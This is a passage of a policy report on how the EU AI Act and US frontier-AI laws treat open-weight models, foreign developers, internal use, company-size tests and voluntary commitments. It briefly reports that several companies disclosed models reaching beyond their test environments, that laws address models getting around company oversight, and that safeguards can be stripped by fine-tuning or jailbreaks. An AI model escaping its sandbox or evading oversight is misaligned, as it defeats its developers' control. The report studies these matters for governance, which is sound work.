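|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Users must keep the copyright notice | Passes |
| Modified MIT | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" | Probably passes |
| Llama 4 Community License | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date need a separate licence from Meta | Fails |

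Kimi K2 is the hardest to classify. Its extra condition takes effect at a certain number of users, much like one of the terms that disqualify a licence. But the condition only requires attribution, which the Commission permits, and even the largest company can keep using the model without Moonshot's permission.

Meta's licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption, even though nearly every company in the world is small enough to use Maverick for free. It requires companies with very many users to get a separate licence, which the Commission gives as an example of an unacceptable restriction. Meta's use policy also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. The Commission says even security checks on users must not unfairly discriminate by country of origin.

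All three models came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### Open weights under the American laws

None of the three state laws exempts open-source models. California's definition of a frontier model, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not mention licences. The definitions and duties in the FRONTIER Act's July text contain no exemption either.

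In practice, the high threshold exempts most open-weight developers from these laws, whatever their licence. A legal summary on Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, although analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Publishing the weights of a model above the threshold would count as deployment under the FRONTIER Act, because the U.S. House of Representatives text includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying". The developer would have to publish a transparency report before or at the time of release. If it had first offered the model only through a website, publishing the weights later could count as a substantial modification and require a second report.

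Other duties would have less effect after the release. A large developer must explain in its framework how it protects "nonpublic" weights, so this duty no longer covers the published ones. The developer must still report critical safety incidents, but it will probably learn of fewer because it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would by default also apply to modified versions of the model's weights. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

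An open release might also help other developers argue that their models are less risky. The bill counts help with building a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could point to an open-weight model that already provides it. A separate exclusion for public information applies only if the source is "other than a foundation model". This suggests that the drafters did not want developers to use one model to justify the risks of another, but the phrase "not publicly available" still leaves room for that argument.

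### A model that passes through several companies

Suppose company A trains a general text model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and publishes it under the MIT licence. Four unrelated companies then build on it.

| Company | What it does | Duties under the EU's model rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trains and publishes the model | Copyright policy and training summary |
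| B | Hosts A's model for paying customers | None |
| C | Trains A's model further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | None, because it adds less than a third |
| D | Merges C's version with another open model, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Unclear |
| E | Builds D's model into an agent that uses software tools, and sells it | None |

B has no duties because the model rules apply only to a provider, and A was the first to supply the model in the EU. E may have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, depending on what the agent does.

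Merging two models takes very little compute, so D may appear to have changed C's version only slightly. But the Commission's counting rules include the compute behind all the merged parts, which totals 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't address merging, so D can't be sure whether it is the provider of a new model. If it is, that model is presumed to have systemic risk and D must notify the Commission.

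If a single company did the work of A and C and kept the model closed, its total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and it would have all the systemic-risk duties. When A and C are separate, neither has those duties unless the Commission designates the model.

The open-source exemption accounts for only a small part of this gap. If A had sold copies of the weights instead, it would owe more documentation, but the later companies' duties would be the same. Publishing the weights has a bigger effect because C and D don't need A's permission, and A can't later take the model away from them.

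Most of these steps are lawful design choices. Companies may publish a model that falls below the threshold, host someone else's model or make a modest change to it. But if A hired C to do the second stage of training, A's total would pass 10^25 and A would have to notify the Commission, because the Commission treats work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own.

It would also be misuse to claim the exemption for a model with a disqualifying licence, to withhold the instructions so that only paying customers could run the model, or to publish a weak version and claim the exemption for a stronger one kept closed.

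Few companies are likely to publish a model just to qualify for the open-source exemption. It spares them from preparing two sets of documents and perhaps from paying for a representative, but they have to give competitors a model that may have cost millions to train. A bank that set up a conduit, by contrast, saved on capital and could still profit from the loans. Developers more often publish for commercial reasons, such as attracting users and outside contributors, so when capability moves outside the regulatory perimeter this way, avoiding the rules is usually not the motive.

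### How close open models are to the frontier

Developers of several well-known open models have published enough information to estimate the models' pre-training compute with the design formula, 6 × P × D. For mixture-of-experts models, the estimates in the table use only the active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
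| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Only Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and none of the four exceeds the American one. The estimates leave out later training, but adding 20% for it, roughly the share in DeepSeek's R1, would not move any model across a threshold. The leading open models of late 2026 are newer and may have used considerably more compute.

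Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If these gaps hold, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model in January could be available in a downloadable model between May and August.

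The gap can also be expressed in compute. At the growth rates cited earlier, leading developers gain the equivalent of 8 to 30 times as much training compute each year. A lag of four months therefore corresponds to a factor of about two to three, and a lag of seven months to a factor of about three to seven.

These estimates may understate how far open models are behind the best models. As with distilled models, good test scores can hide weaker performance on long tasks, particularly if the developer tuned the model for the tests. Laboratories also keep some of their strongest models private. The Institute's range covers only one field. The gap also depends on a few companies, any of which could stop publishing its models.

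### Whether the exemption is justified

Published weights let researchers study a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments on an unchanged copy, and test how easily its safeguards can be removed, none of which they can do through a website. Researchers don't need the developer's permission, so they can look for faults that the developer missed or would prefer not to discuss. Open models also help competition, because a start-up can adapt one without paying for a large training run or depending on a rival's prices.

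These are good reasons to want open models, but they justify the exemption only if the extra documentation would discourage developers from publishing. That seems plausible for a university or a company with five employees, but much less so for a company that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on training.

The strongest argument against the exemption is that nobody can recall published weights. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but copies will remain on other people's machines. The provider of a closed model can block a dangerous user or repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once. The publisher of an open model can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from either version.

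The transparency argument for the exemption is also weak when applied to the technical documentation for the authorities. That documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer doesn't have to publish any of this to qualify for the exemption, and outsiders can't recover it from the weights. The argument is stronger for the documents meant for companies that build on an open model, because they can find most of what they need in the published instructions and a second set would add little.

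Lawmakers could therefore keep exempting open-source developers from providing documents to other companies, but end their exemption from providing documents to the authorities. This would cost large developers very little, and a short form could be enough for small ones. But it would not stop the release of a dangerous model, because the Act requires developers to give the authorities these documents only on request.

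A test before release would do more, and the revoked US executive order on AI offers useful wording for one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the order's broad definition included models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards. For open weights, this would mean that the developer trains its model to stop refusing, tests what it can do, and only then decides whether to publish it.

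Lawmakers would still have to decide which models need the test. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 added a second criterion to its compute threshold, covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This could have covered some efficient open models, but developers and regulators would have had to agree on which benchmarks to use.

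A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, took a stricter approach. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would ban developers from deploying a covered model, including by open-source release, unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. But the bill also relied on a high compute threshold, so it would probably not have covered any model in the table above.

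The best narrow design would require testing before release and use capability to choose which models need it. Most small developers could then publish freely, while the few with models close to the frontier would have to test them while they could still decide not to publish.

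## Training, hosting or using a model beyond a law's reach

A duty to test a model before release binds only the developers a law can reach. A company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access in a third, so every AI law needs some link between the model and the law's territory.

### What connects a law to a model

The EU's rules apply when a company supplies a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, wherever the company is located. The European Commission counts online access, cloud services, downloads and physical copies as supply, as well as chatbots and mobile apps that contain the model.

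New York's law covers only models with some link to the state, but California's covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. That wording, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, doesn't mention a place. Under one law firm's interpretation, published on Mondaq, the California, New York and Illinois laws all reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

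The FRONTIER Act's July text would cover an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", meaning trade between US states or between the US and other countries. The model must also be available or in use in that commerce. A foreign developer with American customers would almost certainly be covered, while one that sells only in its own country probably would not.

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue trains a general text model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Suppose also that the law firm's reading is correct and that Congress passes the July text. In the table, "abroad" means outside both the EU and the US.

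| What the company does | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and hosts the model abroad, and sells online access worldwide | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Trains the model in California and uses it only internally | Usually not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Trains and sells the model abroad, and blocks EU and US users | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
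| Does the same, but another firm builds the model into a product for the EU and the US | The other firm is the provider | Unclear | Unclear |

Moving the training run or the servers abroad doesn't free a company from the laws in the first row, because it still sells to the same customers. A model running in Singapore is still available on the EU market if a customer in Madrid can use it. A company may have good reasons to train abroad, such as cheaper electricity, but it has to give up customers to escape these laws.

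The last row is difficult for the American laws because only a firm that didn't train the model offers it in the US. Either the laws apply to a developer that tried to stay out of the US market, or nobody has duties under them. The EU has a rule for this case.

### When someone else brings a model into the EU

Suppose a Brazilian developer supplies a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in the EU. The Commission treats the model as being on the EU market as soon as the program is on the market there. The Brazilian developer is then the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

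The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also rule out building the model into products intended for the EU. If the Canadian company goes ahead anyway, it becomes the provider.

This rule ensures that the model always has a provider, but the provider may be unable to do what the Act requires. The Canadian company would have to document how the Brazilian developer trained and tested the model, and summarise training data it may never have seen. The developer has no duty under the Act to help, because it excluded the EU. A careful company would get the information by contract or choose another model. If it did neither, the Commission could still act against it, because it would be selling in the EU.

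It may also be hard to tell whether a developer has excluded the EU clearly enough. Meta's restriction on Llama 4's multimodal models depends on where the licensee is based rather than where it sells. On its own, the restriction would not stop an American company from selling Europeans a product that contains one of these models, so Meta could still be the provider. People can also easily copy open weights across borders, whatever the licence allows.

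### Representatives and enforcement

Regulators also need a way to make a foreign company comply. Article 54 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires most providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they supply a model there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its documentation and met its other duties. It also keeps a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market and gives information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

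A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. The representative can therefore warn the AI Office as well as serve as a point of contact, but it can only judge what the provider shows it. Article 54 doesn't make it liable for the provider's fines.

The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market is probably more useful against a company that has no property in Europe but wants customers there. It would do little to a developer that has already published its weights and earns nothing in Europe.

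California relies on financial penalties. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that only the state's Attorney General can recover them, through a civil action. A foreign developer with no American assets could lose the case and not pay, since courts in many countries refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The U.S. House text would require the statement to list the developer's main place of business, any U.S. offices and its significant owners. The penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day. But the government would have to go to court to collect this penalty too, and the registration clause doesn't require a developer to have a U.S. office or agent.

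### Products withheld from Europe

Companies sometimes keep AI products out of markets with strict rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

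Of the 68 delays and non-releases in the data, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity or missing language support. Data protection law was the most common regulatory cause, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models.

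GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. GovAI also had to infer the causes from public sources, and companies may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay when their product isn't ready.

A model can be available in a region before the product built on it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached EU users as a web app 71 days after its US release, when it ranked as the world's most capable model. But European developers could build on it through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as American developers. Under today's rules, that access alone would place the model on the EU market.

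Apple held back its Siri AI assistant from iPhones and iPads in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms. It said regulators had rejected every proposal it made under the Act, according to Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. As of June 2026 there was no timeline for a European release. Like the data protection cases, this suggests that companies will withhold products because of regulation, but it does not show that a compute threshold has made them do so.

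### Why most companies stay in large markets

The same data show that withholding is unusual. Nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU without delay, and delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that its developer had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that delays declined because companies had become more commercial and so had more reason to sell widely, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies.

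As a rough example, suppose a company has $8 billion in yearly revenue and earns a fifth of it in the EU. Leaving the EU market would cost it $1.6 billion in sales every year, while the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of global turnover would be $240 million. Complying would have to be very expensive before leaving made sense.

Companies' decisions to delay or leave depend on more than market size. The UK is a smaller market than the EU and has broadly similar data protection law, yet it had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because the EU enforces its law more aggressively and has been slower to explain how it applies to language models. Companies will also leave or stay for reasons unrelated to European law. For example, Anthropic pulled its widely available Fable model and a restricted version of another model, Mythos, because of US export controls. GovAI thinks American national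 security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

California also has power over developers because so many of them are based there. Morrison Foerster cites the governor's claim that the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. On the day the Illinois House passed its AI bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the California, New York and Illinois requirements, according to Mondaq. This is some evidence that state laws can shape what a company does everywhere, although OpenAI is based in California and could not easily have avoided that state's law.

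### Chinese developers and SB 53

GovAI's data cover only American companies, which have offices, staff and large sales in the places that regulate them. A Chinese developer may have none of these in California, even if Californians use its models.

It remains unclear whether any large Chinese developer has published the documents that SB 53 requires, and many may not have to. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law would not cover DeepSeek's then-latest models because they had used too little training compute. Yet tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that those models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (attempts to take over a model or get around its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

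The estimates for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 in the previous section are also far below 10^26 operations, so neither model would bring its developer under the law, even though Qwen3's developer, Alibaba, is a large company. If a Chinese company has not filed a report, it could therefore be breaking the law, or its models could be below the threshold.

California could reduce this uncertainty by stating which developers it considers covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published a year after the law passed, still listed this among the choices the state had to make. But naming a foreign company would not make it pay a penalty.

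### Using a model without releasing it

A developer can also keep its strongest model for its own staff, who might use it for months to write software, design experiments or generate training data for a smaller model that the company sells. Access to a large market is then a weaker reason to comply, because the developer can keep selling its other products there.

The three approaches treat internal use differently:

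| | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When internal use is covered | It is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU | The developer has trained a frontier model and is large | The developer has trained a frontier model, operates in commerce and is large |
| Regular reports on internal use | No fixed schedule | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
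| Regular outside review of internal use | None required by the guidelines | None | At least every six months for very large developers |

If a company used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Germany, the model would probably count as placed on the market under the Commission's guidelines, because the screening affects the applicants' rights, but it probably would not if the company used it only for research in California.

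The hidden teacher discussed earlier is a harder case. If a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the training data for a student model it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the teacher was essential to the product. The company could answer that its customers receive only the student and that the teacher's role ended before the sale. The guidelines don't specify how close the connection between the teacher and the product has to be. If the Commission's argument succeeded, the law would cover many teacher models whose training compute the counting rules leave out.

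It is also unclear when a developer's duties begin. A provider may have to notify the European Commission before training ends, but a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the EU market. The Commission likewise describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer with no plans to release its model in the EU therefore appears to have no duties while it trains the model and uses it elsewhere. The Commission had promised to clarify the duties that apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

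California covers the period before release more directly. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, according to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025). The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deployment "or extensive internal use", in the words of A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. How much internal use counts as extensive is open to argument.

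A large developer can replace California's three-month reporting schedule with another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing, as Wilson Sonsini's *California enacts major AI safety legislation for frontier AI developers* (2025) explains. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would have to agree to the change. The bill would also require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. Any developer reporting a serious incident would have to say whether it involved internal use.

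None of this applies to smaller frontier developers, so the lab with no revenue in the earlier example could use its 2 × 10^26 model internally for a year without publishing anything under either text. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but the authorities might not otherwise know that the model was in use.

Some releases fall between internal use and a public launch. Anthropic gave selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, early access to Mythos, according to CEPS (2026), a European think tank. Such sharing would normally count as deployment under the American texts. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer postpone its public report when it shares a model confidentially for security reasons, provided it sends the report to the government by the time access begins. This seems a sensible compromise, since the government would still learn of the model while the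 public report is delayed.

### What US swaps rules did about foreign affiliates

Finance has dealt with a similar problem in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a borrower's default. Before the 2008 crisis, the American insurer AIG sold protection against defaults through a subsidiary that ran much of the business from London. AIG had guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations, so the losses fell on the American parent, which the US government then rescued.

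Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which applied US swaps rules to activities abroad that have a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce. In 2013 guidance, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main US swaps regulator, put particular weight on guarantees. If an American company guaranteed a foreign affiliate's swaps, the affiliate had to count all its swap dealing towards the amount at which it had to register as a dealer. The regulator took a similar approach to foreign affiliates that passed their risk back to American affiliates through further swaps.

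Several large US banks then removed the guarantees from their foreign affiliates, which took many of the affiliates' trades with other foreign firms outside the rules. The banks still owned the affiliates and might well have rescued them to protect their own reputations, as they had with conduits. In 2020 the regulator added a test that could cover large foreign subsidiaries without a guarantee, but the test excluded subsidiaries of bank groups that the Federal Reserve already supervised.

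The "direct and significant" test could transfer to AI fairly well. It would let a country regulate a model based on the model's effects there, wherever the developer trained or hosted it. Looking at a whole corporate group also makes sense, because an American company could have a foreign subsidiary train a model that the parent's engineers then use.

AI has no close counterpart to the financial guarantee, which identifies in advance who will bear a loss, in a contract that regulators can ask to see. A hospital harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no connection with the company that trained the model. For internal use, a law could instead apply to whoever controls the model, and treat a parent company as its operator if the parent's staff can use it or decide who else may. Such a law would still not cover a foreign developer with no staff, affiliates or customers in the country,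 even if someone used its model to cause harm there.

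## Company size tests, named companies and voluntary commitments

A large developer may train dozens of models, change them every few weeks and never release some of them, but it remains one company with one set of managers. Lawmakers therefore often regulate the company as well as its models. They can use a size test, which covers any developer above a certain revenue or level of spending, or a list of names, which in AI has usually meant the companies that signed voluntary commitments.

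### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that whether frontier AI rules apply should depend on a characteristic of the company. Their sample clause would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

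They argue in part that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability. They add that some serious risks don't come from a model's properties. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to review its safety decisions. Risks can also come from a combination of models. A company's best agent might lack knowledge of dangerous biology that one of its weaker models has, and someone with access to both could do more than with either alone.

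Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. The American laws require a transparency report with each new frontier model, so someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned or combined version is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it trains, stores or runs, and report separately when it makes a major risky decision. They are wary of rules that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, because such rules would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

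Their main precedent is finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, since a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after shipping it. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like a bank's product than a drug, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and its developer has to keep responding.

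But shadow banking grew by avoiding rules of this kind. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that regulators and courts already have ways to look past artificial corporate structures. They also expect attempts at avoidance to be obvious, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

That is a reasonable answer to a developer that splits its spending among subsidiaries, as a bank might set up a conduit, but it doesn't help with an independent company that reaches a dangerous capability on a small budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based rules may not be adequate if such capabilities spread well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own.

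*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends compute thresholds partly on the grounds that they automatically exempt small developers, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Compute thresholds and spending tests can therefore both spare small companies, although a fixed compute threshold will spare fewer of them as training gets cheaper.

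Spending, like compute, is only a proxy, so a spending test can miss the same efficient developers as a compute threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. The full cost could have been many times higher and still far below $1 billion.

The spending test is better at covering a rich company that makes efficient models. The company in the earlier example, with $8 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, has no duties under the American laws. The sample clause would cover the company and the activities around all its models if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI development.

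### Revenue and spending tests

California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Revenue is easy to check, and a company with large sales can usually afford a compliance department. But revenue can have little to do with what a company has built, so a well-funded lab with no customers can train a model with more than 10^26 operations and escape those duties.

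Such labs exist, although none is known to have trained a model that large. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without offering a product.

The FRONTIER Act's July text narrows this gap by also counting what a developer spends. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts spending "without regard to" how the company treats it in its accounts. Suppose a lab spends $1.2 billion developing a model and spreads the cost over four years in its accounts. Over the first three years, the accounts would show $900 million in expenses, which is under the bill's $1 billion threshold, but the bill would count the full $1.2 billion.

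Counting 36 months of spending, including spending by affiliates, makes it harder for a company to stay below the threshold by spreading costs across years or sister companies. But under the 36-month window, a lab that spent $1.2 billion on one model and then cut back would leave the "large" tier about three years later, even if it still ran the model every day.

The three tests can give completely different answers. Suppose each of these companies has trained a model above 10^26 operations:

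- A lab has no revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI development in 36 months, including $1.5 billion in the last calendar year.
- A start-up has $30 million in yearly revenue and spends $700 million a year on AI development.
- A retailer has $20 billion in yearly revenue and has spent $400 million on a single AI project.

| | Large under the state laws | Large under the FRONTIER Act | Covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause |
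|---|---|---|---|
| Lab without revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up | No | Yes | No |
| Retailer | Yes | No | No |

The lab spends the most on AI but has only the basic duties under the American texts. The state laws have no spending test, and the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so the lab would not appear in the bill's public register of large developers.

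Replacing "and" with "or" would make the definition too broad, because any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years would count as large, even if it had spent fairly little on AI. Dropping the revenue test would be simpler, since a developer that has spent $1 billion can afford an audit, whether the money came from customers or investors.

It would rarely make sense for a lab to postpone its first sales to stay in the lowest tier, since the lost sales would probably cost more than the audit. Most labs without revenue lack it because they are new or their investors are patient, so the gap would exist even if no lab tried to exploit it.

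### Four sets of promises

Governments have also asked particular companies to make promises. The table compares four sets of these promises. The last column lists some capable developers that did not sign, including companies that were very new at the time.

| | Signatories | Main promises | Enforcement | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Test models, protect unreleased weights, report capabilities and limits | None | xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
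| Seoul summit, 2024 | 20 companies, including most leading US developers and China's Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | Publish a safety framework, set risk limits, stop if a model can't be kept within them | None | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than 20 companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Documentation and copyright measures; a safety framework for models with systemic risk | Through the AI Act, which also binds companies that don't sign | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
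| White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba |

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the terms changed between the first two rounds. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so they did not cover a new model that merely matched GPT-4. The September commitments applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one.

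In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the safety frameworks they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The EU code differs from the others because it is tied to a law, the AI Act. A provider can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, but one that refuses has the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but its models remained inside the regulatory perimeter. A company that stays off one of the other three lists often has no legal duty to do what the signatories promised.

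Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the 2026 Accord at a state dinner, circulated a draft and signed it at the White House the following week, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the signatories agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

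The Accord asks companies to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that models don't break into computer systems. The last request was justified because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes.

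The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the Accord does not provide for a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could check six companies against different standards.

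The Accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but the companies must still obey existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Commission could in principle argue that a company deceived the public by breaking a published promise, but it would have to show that the promise was specific enough to break.

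### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues checked the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 60% and took the top six places.

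The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Each company had three indicators, so 17% is about eight of a possible 48 points, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some commitments were also a poor fit for some signatories, since a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect. The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because the companies might have done the same work without signing.

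In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what companies had promised after Seoul. They scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry is judged by a standard borrowed from much older ones. But a developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most of these companies could promise considerably more by copying practices already in use.

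Many of the promises were also too vague to check. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or did not make clear who would decide. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which suggests that the Accord's second layer would be new to some developers, at least as a written commitment. Stelling and colleagues rated only what the documents promised, so a company with a detailed framework could score well even if it ignored the framework.

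Companies can also rewrite their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. The advocacy group ARI, which wants binding federal rules, claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

### How lists go out of date

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, days before the White House named the first seven companies to sign its voluntary AI commitments. xAI never joined them, although its models soon competed with theirs. DeepSeek was also founded in 2023. Both companies were outside the commitments because they were new, and neither had to restructure or move abroad to stay outside. The next leading developer may also be new.

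People can leave a listed company and take much of its ability with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so a list drawn up a year earlier would have missed it. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati started, and Safe Superintelligence are absent from the 2026 Accord. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, one of the first seven White House signatories, but Inflection stayed on the list and signed the Seoul commitments two months later. Microsoft had signed both sets of commitments too, but if the staff had joined a company that had signed neither, the commitments would not have applied to their new employer.

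Mergers and name changes are easier to track, but a list of named companies still needs a rule for them. Musk signed the Accord for xAI, while the White House's December statement names SpaceX, another of his companies. The difference hardly matters for a voluntary promise, but a law that imposed duties on xAI by name would need to specify when a parent company or successor took them over.

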